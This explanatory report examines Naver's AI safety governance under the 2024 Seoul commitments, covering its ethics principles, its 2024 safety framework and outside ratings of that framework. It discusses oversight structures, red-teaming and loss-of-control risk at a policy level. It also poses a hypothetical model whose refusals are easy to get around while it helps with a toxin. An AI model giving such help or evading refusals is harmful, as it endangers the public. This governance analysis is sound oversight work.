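# Naver's internal governance and accountability under the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

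## What Naver promised in Seoul and the governance it already had (2021 to May 2024)

Naver is a South Korean internet company that runs the country's most popular search engine, along with shopping, payment, webtoon and cloud services. It was founded in 1999 and has been listed on the KOSPI, the main board of the Korean stock exchange, since 2008. Naver's *Integrated Report 2023* (2024) gives its 2023 revenue as 9.67 trillion won, with 37 percent coming from search and display advertising and under 5 percent from cloud services. Byun Dae-gyu chairs the seven-member board, which includes the chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon.

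Naver also trains its own large language models. The first was HyperCLOVA, in May 2021. By August 2023 the company had a successor, HyperCLOVA X, and had built a chatbot on it. An AI search feature followed a month later.

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the UK government announced that it and South Korea had secured safety promises from 16 AI companies. Naver and Samsung Electronics were the only Korean firms among them. The promises, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, are eight numbered paragraphs, mostly about dangerous models. Two of them, Commitments VI and VII, cover how a company organises responsibility for safety and what it tells the public about that.

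### What Commitments VI and VII require

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, hosts the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In Commitments I to V, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. They promise to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all. They also promise to keep investing in their ability to do all this.

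Commitment VI is a single sentence in which a company promises to adhere to Commitments I to V by developing and continuously reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and by assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. Because the governance has to serve the first five commitments, a company with a well-staffed ethics office has not met Commitment VI if nobody in that office deals with thresholds. The text sets no interval for the reviews, does not define "sufficient", and does not require the responsible person to be senior or independent of the product teams.

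Commitment VII is a promise of public transparency about how the company implements I to VI, so it covers the internal structure too. A company with excellent governance could break it by keeping that governance private. The company may withhold information that would increase risk, or reveal sensitive commercial information, to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Even then, it should share the details with trusted actors such as its home government, as appropriate. Neither exception seems to cover an organisation chart. Knowing which committee decides on a release would not help somebody build a weapon. A safety budget is a more plausible commercial secret, though disclosing a rough headcount would probably be harmless.

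For an outsider who wants to check on Naver, the two paragraphs come down to four questions:

1. Has Naver named the bodies that answer for Commitments I to V?
2. Has it assigned roles within them, and given them people and money?
3. Does it review the structure, and can outsiders see when it did so and what changed?
4. Has it published how the structure works in practice, as well as how it should work?

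The text sets only one deadline, which required companies to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit in France, held in Paris in February 2025. Commitment VI has no deadline of its own, although it would be odd for a company to try to meet it with a framework that doesn't say who is responsible. Companies may change their approach later if they publicly explain the change and their reasons.

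The commitments are voluntary by their own terms, and they create no inspector, complaints procedure or penalty. The UK government page that hosts them, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists one change since first publication, the addition of new signatories by February 2025. Any pressure Naver felt to comply had to come from concern for its reputation or from outsiders who compared its documents with its promises.

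The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Naver is badly placed to argue that HyperCLOVA X never qualified, as a company of its size otherwise could, because it signed the commitments and had already described the model as "a frontier AI" in its own case study, Futurium's *AI for people*, on a European Commission website.

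### The 2021 AI Ethics Principles

By May 2024, Naver already had a set of ethics principles, which it had written with the Seoul National University AI Policy Initiative (SAPI), a university research group it had been consulting since 2018. Naver described the drafting in unusual detail in a 2021 joint report with SAPI. In February 2020, SAPI supplied reference material and advised the company to begin from its own values. Agenda Research, Naver's industry and policy research department, then worked with SAPI on a study of the company's technology and philosophy, which became the basis for the principles. Naver's technology leaders reviewed a draft in November 2020. They worried that the Korean word for "reliable" in the safety clause could be read as "trustworthy", a much bigger promise, and Naver removed the word. After an online meeting with staff on 3 February 2021, Naver and SAPI presented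 the principles publicly on 17 February.

Naver already had a draft of its principles in November 2020, the month before a Korean start-up launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The chatbot soon produced discriminatory remarks and leaked personal data. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024) describes the scandal as a clarion call to the Korean technology industry. It came too late to prompt Naver's draft, but it may well have made the principles more welcome. Lim directs SAPI, so the article is partly a participant's account. The article also reports that the government's AI ethics standards of December 2020 were not binding and openly favoured self-regulation. Naver was therefore choosing its own governance in these years, much as it would in Seoul.

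Naver's five principles are human-centred AI, respect for diversity, a balance between explainability and convenience, safety in service design, and privacy with data security. The fourth is closest to the Seoul commitments. In it, Naver (2021) promises to design AI services that do not harm people at any stage of the service, and describes harm as a threat to life or physical injury. This promise applies to services, such as a smart speaker or a shopping assistant, whereas the Seoul commitments start earlier, with the model, and cover dangers that may appear in training before any service exists.

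The principles provide little governance. The preamble binds "every one of us at NAVER", but the document gives no office the task of applying the principles and provides no route for a dispute. In the 2021 report, Naver planned an internal channel where developers could ask questions, two further reports with SAPI on how the principles worked in practice, and a programme to share the experience with start-ups. It also planned to keep improving the principles and to add clauses where cases showed a need. It has added none, and the copy it distributes today, now managed by a safety unit created in 2026, has the same five principles in the same words. Perhaps no case exposed a gap, but five years without an edit is weak evidence of continuous review.

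### CHEC, the ethics consultation

In 2022, Naver added a procedure for applying its principles, called CHEC (Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethical Considerations). Naver gave the fullest description of it in December 2024, in a presentation at the UN office in Geneva. The consultation begins while a team is still planning an AI service and continues until after launch. Policy staff discuss with the planners and developers how the service might affect society and suggest improvements, which the team uses to improve the service. Naver then uses the lessons from each case to make the principles more concrete.

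The service team and Naver's policy staff are involved, with academics from SAPI as outside advisers. Park Woo-chul, the lawyer who gave the Geneva talk, belonged to the Policy and RM Agenda team, according to a Naver press release (2024).

Nothing in either account suggests that CHEC's advice binds the service team. Naver stresses in both that CHEC is not a one-sided inspection, and it mentions no power to delay a launch and no procedure for a team that disagrees with the advice. The service team probably makes the final decision. Naver has since replaced CHEC with a second version that also covers safety.

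One argument for this approach, which Park made in Geneva, is that ethics principles turn into platitudes when the people applying them do not understand how a service gets built. Developers are also more likely to bring a half-finished idea to a colleague who wants to help than to one who can veto it, and early advice is easier to follow. Consultation is probably the better design for most of what Naver makes. But Commitment IV requires a company to be ready to drop a model it wants to release, and a consultation cannot make that happen unless someone with authority backs it.

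The ethical questions Naver was working on in 2022 also had little to do with whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. That December it published a case study with SAPI about a search feature in which dinosaurs answer children's questions, and about CLOVA CareCall, a service that phones older people who live alone. Naver said CareCall users ought to know that they are talking to a machine, but that a reminder in every call would spoil the comfort the calls were meant to give. Its solution was to have the system explain what it is during the conversation and, if asked its age, reply that it is an AI and has none.

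In Naver's September 2022 interview *The Agenda Research team* (2022), the team behind the principles described its role as raising public awareness of projects that reflect the company's "sincerity and philosophy", and working with academics so that new technologies win social consensus. It also produced an annual report on online sellers. The unit closest to AI ethics at Naver was therefore partly a communications team, and no source shows that it had authority over the engineers.

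Ha Jung-woo, who headed Naver's Future AI Center in 2024, told Asia Business Daily that the company had seen HyperCLOVA as a double-edged sword even before its release and had set up a separate red team for research and development. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and this one was the closest thing in Naver's earlier governance to the model testing in Commitment I. Ha did not say how large the team was or whom it reported to.

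### The board's Risk Management Committee

The relevant board-level body was the Risk Management Committee, which existed by 2022 at the latest. In a 2023 letter to shareholders, Naver listed it as one of five board committees, alongside those for audit, the nomination of outside directors, leadership and pay, and ESG (environmental, social and governance matters). The five committees held 31 meetings in total in 2022, and the full board met 14 times.

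According to Naver's letter, independent directors filled every seat on every committee except ESG and held five of the seven seats on the board. The five include the chair, Byun, whom Naver elsewhere classes as a non-executive director rather than an outside director. Excluding Byun, four of the seven directors (57 percent) were outside directors in April 2024.

If the committee was still wholly independent that spring, its members came from a group of five. Naver's short biographies describe the four outside directors as an accounting professor, a law professor, a former head of Mirae Asset Life Insurance and a co-founder of the investment firm Endowus. The fifth candidate, Byun, has a doctorate in control engineering and built an electronics company. Shareholders had elected the insurance executive and the investor only in March, and Naver cited their expertise in finance and investment,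 according to Asia Business Daily's *Choi Su-yeon, Naver CEO, "Will Strengthen Platform Competitiveness in AI Environment"*. The group was well suited to judge credit risk or a lawsuit, but it would need somebody to raise and explain the question of whether a language model had crossed a danger threshold.

Before the summit, Naver had not described any such person. The committee's name suggests that it oversees business risk in general. Neither the ethics principles nor Naver's accounts of CHEC give the board or its committees any role in AI.

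### Lee Hae-jin at the summit

Naver's founder and Global Investment Officer, Lee Hae-jin, spoke for the company in Seoul on 21 May about cultural diversity. He argued that a search engine offers a choice of results while an AI system usually gives one answer, and that this matters most for children. If a few AI systems dominate, he said, their answers will shape how people see their own history. He therefore wanted many models suited to their own regions, and offered Naver's help to countries that wanted a "sovereign AI".

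He also firmly promised that Naver would publish an AI Safety Framework the following month, well ahead of the Paris deadline. He described it as more specific than the ethics principles and in line with them. In the remarks that Naver released the next day, he did not say who inside the company would be responsible for the framework, and the release does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Concentration of cultural influence is a legitimate worry, but Commitments I to V do not address it, and a framework built around it would have left out most of what Naver had just agreed to.

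### What Naver could reuse and what it still lacked

Naver could easily meet part of Commitment VI. It had a board committee with a majority of outsiders to which it could give the final say, policy staff who were used to working with developers, a university partner, and some capacity for red-teaming. It had also published two reports on its AI ethics work, one of them with worked cases, so it was already partly in the habit of disclosure that Commitment VII calls for.

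Naver's existing governance lacked the parts specific to frontier models. Someone had to be responsible for the thresholds and for assessments during training, and CHEC was poorly suited to this because it starts from a planned service. The review of the governance structure needed a schedule, or at least a visible result. Naver had given neither a headcount nor a budget for CHEC. The largest gap was between the staff and the board. An engineer who thought a model too dangerous to release could ask for a consultation, and the directors could in principle stop the release, but Naver had described no way for the engineer's concern to reach them.

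## The June 2024 framework and its route from staff to board

Naver published its AI Safety Framework (ASF) on 17 June 2024, keeping Lee's promise in under four weeks. *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework*, in the Asia Business Daily, called it the first attempt of its kind in South Korea. Naver later edited the PDF on its corporate website, so the best guide to the 2024 wording is the version that Naver (2024) posted on its CLOVA site on 7 August.

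The ASF addresses loss-of-control risk, in which AI systems cause "severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse risk, in which people turn a system to harmful ends. Naver's example of misuse is developing biochemical weapons. In the Korean edition, Naver (2024) counts both models and services as AI systems. This scope is broader than that of the safety clause in the 2021 principles, which is about the design of services.

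### The three tiers

Naver describes its AI governance in three bullet points. The Future AI Center brings teams together to discuss potential risks "at the field level". The risk management working group then decides which risks to bring to the board. The full board "or the risk management committee" makes the final decision. This gave engineers a way to raise concerns, which was a real improvement on spring 2024.

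Naver set up the Future AI Center on 1 January 2024, directly under the chief executive, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. Ha, the center's head, explained the decision that May in the same newspaper's *Naver Participates in UN AI Advisory Group Report*, saying that AI safety had become a global issue and that the company thought it needed systematic safety governance at the corporate level.

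Ha also ran the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, a subsidiary, and the Future AI Center was meant to advance the technology as well as make it safer. The people responsible for reporting risks from HyperCLOVA X therefore had a stake in its success. The people who understand a model best are usually the ones who built it, so this overlap isn't damning, but it makes the independence of the next tier more important. The centre's size is unclear. The January article mentions a team of about 100, which could mean the new centre but seems more likely to mean the wider group with which Ha oversaw AI strategy.

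The working group is a general body for operational risk across the company. Naver (2025) gives the fullest account of it in its integrated report for 2024. The Policy/RM (risk management) division leads the group, and the heads of specialist risk departments take part. It meets monthly and can call emergency meetings. A support office prepares its meetings and its reports to the board's committee, and a "Head of Integrated Risk Management", whom Naver does not name, presents the company's risks to the directors. Naver's chart of the system shows eight specialist departments, including privacy, information security, finance and legal affairs, but none for AI.

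Naver brought in AI expertise separately, by creating an AI Risk Management Task Force directly under the working group in January 2024. The task force, which includes staff from the Future AI Center, sets policy for managing AI risk throughout a system's life and researches ways to identify, assess and reduce it. It had existed for five months when Naver published the ASF, yet Naver left it out of the three bullet points. The omission is strange because the task force looks like the body most able to assess risks. The task force also blurs the tiers, since staff from the Center work under the group that filters the Center's concerns. That may be an advantage if it means that someone who understands the model takes part in the discussion.

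Whether a case goes to the committee or the full board matters because their members differ. The committee had three members in March 2025, all outside directors, while the full board also includes the chief executive and, since that month, Lee as chairman. In a disagreement between the product side and the safety side about a release, the chief executive would have a vote only if the case went to the full board. Naver does not say which body would take it.

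The ASF gives the chief executive no role of her own, although the Future AI Center reported to her. She was probably the person best placed to stop a release. Ha may have been able to raise a concern faster by speaking to her informally than by using the official route, but outsiders cannot check informal conversations.

### The loss-of-control schedule

Naver assesses loss-of-control risk with a "risk assessment scale" that sorts AI into three levels. Hyper-scale AI has no evaluation cycle. Frontier AI means the most capable systems that exist now or will exist in the next few years, and Naver assesses it every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Naver will set a schedule for future AI once its capabilities are clearer.

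Whether the process starts therefore depends on how HyperCLOVA X is classified. In a blog post on 19 August 2024, Naver (2024) called it both "a frontier AI model" and the world's third hyper-scale generative model. The stricter category should apply, because a frontier model is still a frontier model if it is also large. On that reading, the first quarterly assessment was due in mid-September 2024, and six had fallen due by the end of 2025. However, Naver described the quarterly cycle as a goal, which gives it some leeway.

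The sixfold trigger matters only when progress comes in jumps, as when a company finishes training a much bigger model. With steady progress, the quarterly deadline would come first unless performance grew about 1,300-fold in a year, or sixfold every quarter (6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296).

Whether a model reaches the sixfold trigger depends on what Naver measures. A test score cannot rise sixfold if the model already answers more than a sixth of the questions correctly. Naver suggests the amount of computing as an indicator, which can be counted, but a model trained with five times as much computing as its predecessor would not set off the trigger, however much more capable it was. Naver also gives no baseline for the comparison, which could be the last assessment, the last release or the first HyperCLOVA X.

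A bigger problem is that the scale only determines when assessments happen. The assessment is supposed to examine whether risk rises as systems advance, and Naver says it looks for "signs of alarm", but it doesn't list the signs, the tests, the level of risk that would be too high or what it would do after a bad result. Signatories are meant to define thresholds under Commitment II and set out a response to crossing them under Commitment IV. Without these, the directors at the end of the reporting chain would have had very little to apply.

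### The misuse matrix

For misuse, the framework uses a more practical tool, a four-cell matrix that classifies systems by their purpose and their need for safeguards.

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Low risk: deploy, then monitor | Risk identified: withhold until additional safety measures are taken |
| **Special purpose** | Risk identified: open only to authorised users | High risk: do not deploy |

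Every result in the matrix has a consequence, and one possible consequence is that Naver doesn't release the system. But the columns require teams to know already whether a system needs strong safeguards, which is most of what a risk assessment is supposed to find out. Naver's only instruction for deciding this is that teams should work together to "identify and calculate the probability of risks" over the system's life, and it doesn't say what probability counts as high.

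The "do not deploy" cell is also less firm than it looks. The matrix bans deployment, but in the launch release of 17 June, Naver said that it would withhold systems needing extensive safeguards, whatever their purpose, until further measures had reduced the risk. In the same release, Naver gives a system for developing biochemical materials as an example of one to restrict to qualified users. That puts it in the cell for a low need for safeguards, even though biochemical weapons are Naver's main example of catastrophic misuse. Perhaps Naver regards restricted access as the safeguard, but then it is hard to think of a system that would ever reach the "do not deploy" cell. In the ASF itself, Naver says only that such cases may exist "in theory".

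All four cells are about deployment. None tells Naver to stop training a model, although Commitment IV covers development too.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose Naver trains a general-purpose successor to HyperCLOVA X. Before release, testers find that the model gives a persistent user real help with making a toxin, and that its refusals are easy to get around. No source reports a case like this.

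Someone first has to place the model in the matrix, but Naver doesn't specify who. The testers, the Future AI Center, the task force and the product team could each claim the job. The testers think this general-purpose model needs strong safeguards, which would put it in the cell for models that Naver withholds. A product team with a launch date might argue that a few extra filters reduce the need to "low", which would let Naver deploy the model and monitor it afterwards. The ASF has no procedure for settling such a disagreement.

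If the testers win, the Future AI Center discusses the finding, and the working group then chooses whether to raise it to the board. The framework doesn't require any category of risk to reach the board, not even a model in one of the cells where release is forbidden. If the working group decides that the new filters are good enough, the directors may never hear about the toxin, and neither the testers nor Ha has a stated right to bypass the working group.

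The closest thing to a rule is in Naver's ordinary launch review, which handled more than 1,000 service launches in 2024. Naver says highly complex risks found in that review can go on the working group's agenda. For high-risk launches, the prescribed steps are further consultation with the service team and monitoring after launch. Those steps are sensible for routine product changes, but they would come too late for this model. They also apply to the service built on the model, although the danger is in the model itself.

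The ASF also sets no deadline for moving a case from one tier to the next. The working group might see the case within a month, or at once if it called an emergency meeting, but the committee met five times in 2024, about once every ten weeks. The ASF doesn't specify whether a release has to wait for the board's final decision, so a team could release a model before the board has ruled on it. The matrix calls for withholding the model, but Naver gives nobody the explicit power to enforce that against a team that wants to go ahead.

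If the case does reach the directors and they agree to wait, engineers add safeguards. Under the ASF, Naver should then deploy the model only if these have "proven effective". Naver does not say who decides whether they have, or whether the model goes back to the directors before release, so the engineers who built the safeguards could end up approving them.

If a user gets past the safeguards after the model is released, Naver may well notice, because it promises continuous monitoring. But the ASF has no rules on who can withdraw the model, whether Naver must tell its directors or the government, or whether the incident requires a new assessment. Naver could have adapted its detailed process for service outages, which includes five grades of severity, round-the-clock staff and a review to prevent a repeat.

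### Evidence that the system ran

No source contains a published result from any of the six quarterly assessments due by the end of 2025, or a statement that one took place. Naver may have done the assessments privately, but neither exception in Commitment VII is likely to cover the date of an assessment or the name of the body that received it.

Naver says its red team regularly tested HyperCLOVA X in 14 areas, of which it names five: hate speech, violence, biased information, factual errors and copyright infringement. In April 2024, outsiders attacked language models at a public red-teaming challenge in seven areas, including cyberattacks and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions). This testing is useful, and cyberattacks at least come close to the severe misuse that the Seoul commitments are about, but none of it assesses loss of control. No source connects a test result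 to a decision by the working group or the board.

The board's records also contain little about AI, and no source names an AI item among the 17 agenda items the committee dealt with in 2024. Fifteen of those items were reports that needed no resolution. Naver identifies only a few by subject, such as corruption risk and integrated risk management. AI safety could have come up in one of the broader reports, because Naver lists it as a user-protection issue and key user-protection matters go to the committee.

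The full board's listed resolutions for 2024 concern share grants, loans to subsidiaries, a health and safety plan and similar business, and none adopts the ASF. The board also received 23 reports that Naver does not list, so the directors may have discussed the framework without voting on it. For 2025, the only relevant record is another report on integrated risk management at the committee's first meeting of the year.

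No source gives a budget for AI safety, or a clearer headcount than the ambiguous figure of 100. Naver did publish its results against its 2024 AI safety targets. It released 25 research papers (250 percent of its target), gave ten public lectures on AI (125 percent), and ran seven video training sessions for staff, one of which covered the ASF and CHEC. The results do not include the number of models assessed, cases raised or releases delayed.

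Naver had two good occasions to say more. In November 2024 it presented the ASF in San Francisco, at a conference that the UK AI Safety Institute held to follow up the Seoul commitments. On 5 December it spoke at the UN office in Geneva, at an event on human rights and new technology. By then at least one quarterly assessment should have been complete. Naver's own account of the Geneva talk is mostly about CHEC and briefly describes the ASF as a new policy, with no findings and no example of its use. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shares AI Safety Policy Cases at the UN* covers the talk in the same way. The subject of the event partly explains the emphasis on ethics. Even so, Naver's press release quoted Ha, still head of the Future AI Center, on the company's recognition as "a global leader in AI safety" for enforcing "specific and realistic safety policies", and an example of enforcement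 would have supported that claim better.

Naver's targets for 2025 may be the best evidence of how far it had put the ASF into practice. They included developing a safety management system to assess the potential risks of AI models and services across the company, in time for South Korea's AI Basic Act, and forming a dedicated department for safety compliance. These read more like plans to build what the ASF had described a year earlier, although a company with a working assessment system might still want a better one. Naver (2024) also promises to give its safety governance "concrete shape", in a passage that appears in the PDF now online but not in the August 2024 posting. Naver did not set up the dedicated unit until March 2026.

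## How outside raters judged the structure, from the Paris summit to 2026

The deadline for publishing a safety framework was 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, announced grades for the sixteen companies that had signed in Seoul. The best grade in its Seoul Commitment Tracker was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen had left at least one part of the promise publicly unfulfilled.

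The group named Meta, xAI and Mistral among the ten. Its announcement has no grade for Naver. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve published company policies in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including the ASF, and ten come from the original signatories. The other six signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) are probably the six that got an F. If so, four companies published a policy and still fell short, including Meta and xAI. Naver may well be another, since the ASF lacks the thresholds that Commitment II requires.

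Naver's exact grade would be weak evidence about its governance. The Midas Project describes the commitments as a promise to adopt "red line" policies for evaluating risk, and its general complaint was that the companies' risk thresholds were vague and incomplete. It announced no findings about committees, roles or resources, which Commitment VI covers.

METR lists the policies without grading them. It gives a date of last update for four, those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It gives only a publication date for Naver's, so the list doesn't show that Naver has edited its PDF.

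### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The most detailed outside assessment of Naver's governance comes from SaferAI, a research group that rates how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They chose companies that had "fulfilled their commitments to publish safety frameworks", including Naver. A company could meet that requirement and still get a poor grade from The Midas Project, which looked for every component of the promise rather than just a published framework.

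The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each score runs from 0 percent, when a company doesn't mention the subject, to 100 percent. A score of 50 percent means decent information with important gaps, and 90 percent means comprehensive detail with attention to edge cases. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher did the initial governance scoring for all twelve companies, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

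SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, were based on everything a company had made public. This time the researchers read only the frameworks. They argue that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a research paper may describe something a company did only once, and that counting other documents would favor companies that publish a lot. For Naver, the rule excludes the ethics principles, CHEC, the integrated reports and a 2023 code of ethics for CLOVA Studio, which Naver describes as applying its principles to generative AI.

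### Naver's scores

Naver scored 10 percent overall, against a median of 18 percent. Only Cohere scored lower, at 8 percent. Naver scored 7 percent for identifying risks, 7 percent for analysing them and 8 percent for treating them. It did better on governance, scoring 18 percent against a median of 20 percent, which placed it seventh of the twelve, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.

Stelling and colleagues divide governance into six parts, with twenty criteria in total. The last column below shows Naver's score on each part multiplied by that part's weight.

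| Part | Weight | Naver's score on each criterion | Score for the part | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | Protocol for go/no-go decisions 50%; risk owners, management risk committee and escalation after incidents 0% | 13% | 3.1 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | Advisory committee and central risk function 25%; people who can challenge management and risk reporting to the board 10%; executive risk officer and risk tracking 0% | 12% | 2.3 |
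| Audit | 20% | External audit 10%; internal audit 0% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Oversight | 20% | Board risk committee 90%; oversight body outside the board 0% | 45% | 9.0 |
| Culture | 10% | Commitment from the top 25%; risk culture and speak-up culture 0% | 8% | 0.8 |
| Transparency | 5% | Description of the governance structure 75%; public reporting of risks and information-sharing 10% | 32% | 1.6 |

The points add up to just under 18. The paper also gives a governance score of 17 percent, apparently because the description of Naver's governance structure gets 75 percent in the main text and 50 percent in an appendix. With the lower figure, the total is 17.5 before rounding differences. The overall score is 10 percent either way, but a one-point gap between Naver and another company clearly means very little.

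Naver's 50 percent for go/no-go decisions, which presumably reflects the misuse matrix, was weak compared with other companies' scores. Six companies scored 75 percent, and only xAI and Cohere scored below Naver. Naver's 25 percent for a central risk function, however, was the second-best result, behind only NVIDIA's. It earned that score by naming the risk management working group.

Naver was rated higher than Google DeepMind on governance partly because it names its governance bodies. Google DeepMind listed three councils that review safety decisions in an earlier framework, but later replaced the list with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". Naver is therefore more open about its structure, which counts in its favor under Commitment VII, but this doesn't make the structure itself stronger.

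### The sentence worth nine points

Half of Naver's governance score comes from one criterion, the board risk committee. Naver scored 90 percent on it, tying with OpenAI for the highest score among the twelve companies, and no other company scored above 25 percent. Stelling and colleagues support the score with one sentence from the ASF, in which Naver gives the final decision to the board or its Risk Management Committee.

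Naver has a good case for a high score on this criterion. The checklist asks for a specific board-level body, ideally a committee that focuses on risk, and Naver has one. On paper, Naver's directors have a stronger position than OpenAI's because they are supposed to make the final decision themselves, while at OpenAI the leadership decides and a board committee may reverse the decision.

Still, the 90 percent score seems inconsistent with the study's own scale, because one sentence can't give comprehensive detail or cover edge cases. The criterion also concerns oversight of "all decisions involving risk", but under the ASF the working group chooses which risks the directors hear about. OpenAI's framework gives its committee the right to demand reports and information. Naver promises its directors nothing similar, so their committee has the final say but depends heavily on the people below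 it for information. The same researchers gave Naver only 10 percent for reporting risks to senior management and the board.

If the researchers had given Naver 50 percent for its board committee, its governance score would have been about 14 percent. If they had given it zero, the score would have been about 9 percent, below Magic and above only Cohere.

Naver's other 90 percent has a similar weakness. It is for the frequency of evaluations, where the ASF's quarterly schedule and sixfold trigger put Naver second only to Anthropic. That one criterion supplies 4.5 of the roughly 8 points that Naver earned for treating risks. Together, the board committee and the schedule account for about a third of Naver's overall score:

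- The board committee gives 9 points on governance, which is a quarter of the overall score, so it adds 2.25 points.
- The schedule gives 4.5 points on risk treatment, also a quarter of the total, so it adds about 1.1 points.

Evidence of practice is also especially thin for these two promises. The researchers acknowledge that their method can overrate a company that makes detailed promises and doesn't keep them. They give the example of xAI, which promised to share evaluation results but then released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model and its tests). They do not accuse Naver of anything similar, though they had no way to check.

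### Where Naver scored nothing

Naver scored zero on nine of the twenty governance criteria, but many of its competitors did no better. Only G42, an Emirati company, has a clearly described management-level risk committee, and most of the twelve companies scored nothing for an executive risk officer or for internal audit. It would be unfair to present these weaknesses as peculiar to Naver.

Two of the zeros matter most for the Seoul commitments because their criteria are closest to the wording of Commitment VI, "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". One is for risk owners, the named people or executives responsible for each risk, and the other is for an executive risk officer "with sufficient resources". The ASF has tiers of committees but doesn't name an official responsible for misuse or loss of control. By comparison, Microsoft scored 75 percent for risk owners by stating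 that its Executive Officers, or their delegates, approve each deployment.

Naver scored zero for escalation because the researchers credited it with no procedure for handling incidents, including how it would limit the harm and whom it would tell. It also scored zero for speak-up culture, which concerns employees who think the company is breaking its own rules. Anthropic scored 90 percent on that measure for promising an anonymous channel, protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the official in charge. That route would have especially helped a Naver engineer who disagreed with the working group.

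Naver probably has more governance than these scores reflect. The working group's monthly meetings and the Head of Integrated Risk Management could both have earned points if the researchers had counted the integrated report. If, for illustration, they had given Naver 75 percent for a management risk committee, 25 percent for an executive risk officer and 50 percent for reporting to the board, its governance score would have risen by almost seven points, to about 25 percent. Other companies would have gained from a wider reading too, since Microsoft and Amazon also have plenty of corporate governance outside their AI frameworks.

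Stelling and colleagues answer this objection by saying they chose practices that a company ought to document publicly. That seems right for Commitment VII, because an outsider shouldn't need to combine an AI framework with a chart in an annual report to find out who presents AI risks to the board. But the score is a less reliable measure of whether Naver had the people and procedures that Commitment VI requires.

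### How much a few sentences can change

The scoring gives companies credit for describing a process, whether or not the process is any good. The researchers list this as a limitation, giving the example of a company that gets credit for having a danger threshold even if it is set too high to catch anything.

Companies could earn some of the points with a single sentence. Microsoft scored 50 percent for internal audit by stating that its framework falls under the company's broader governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". It scored 75 percent for speak-up culture with a sentence on its existing channels for reporting concerns. If Naver had been able to write the same two sentences truthfully, and had received the same scores, it would have gained 7.5 points and risen from just below the median to about 25 percent, level with Microsoft, without any new work on its models.

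This makes the governance score easy to improve, and it is odd that Naver missed so many points. Its board already had an audit committee in 2022, for instance, but the researchers found no role for internal audit in the ASF. Naver may not have thought a short document on AI safety was the place to mention its general corporate governance structures.

The scores in the other three groups would be harder to raise by redrafting. Stelling and colleagues fault Naver for having few risk indicators, no risk modelling (working out step by step how a capability could lead to harm) and no explanation of why it covers some risks and not others. Naver names only a few safeguards and doesn't connect them to particular risks. It scored zero for security measures against model theft, and zero for sharing evaluation results with the public or the authorities. Magic was the only other company to score zero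 for sharing results.

### How high the bar is

SaferAI took its criteria from practices in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and the researchers call the result an aspirational benchmark. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent. Naver's score of 10 percent therefore measures it against an ideal, not against what a reasonable AI company would have done in 2024.

A more realistic standard is the researchers' "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matches the best of the twelve on every criterion. This comes to 54 percent overall and 75 percent on governance. Governance has the widest gap between the ceiling and the median, at 55 percentage points. The researchers suggest that this is because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries but may still have to invent methods of risk analysis. As a listed company with independent directors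 and a monthly risk meeting, Naver has more existing governance to draw on than a start-up does, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse for most of its governance zeros.

SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework. G42 came second on governance and received the top score on several criteria, including the management risk committee and external audit. The connection doesn't affect Naver's score, but it is a reason to treat those top scores with a little caution.

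Company size may also matter. The researchers point out that firms with less capable models may face less outside pressure to document their risk management fully. They add that such firms may also find it easier to make ambitious promises, because they are less likely to have to act on them. Naver's framework partly fits both descriptions. It covers most subjects thinly, but it gives the board the final say, which few larger companies do.

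### Ratings that look beyond the framework

Companies can rank differently when a rater looks at more than their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21 percent and Google DeepMind at 20. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers research and other safety practices, Google DeepMind scored 20 percent and Meta only 5. A broader rating of Naver could therefore be higher, because of its red-teaming and published research, or lower, because of the missing assessment results.

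The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes a broader rating, the AI Safety Index. The winter 2025 edition used 33 indicators in six domains. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports results from the July 2026 edition for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not Naver. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

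According to Axios, the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development near danger thresholds. SaferAI's comparison was already becoming outdated because it scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026. Naver's rank could improve simply because its competitors promise less.

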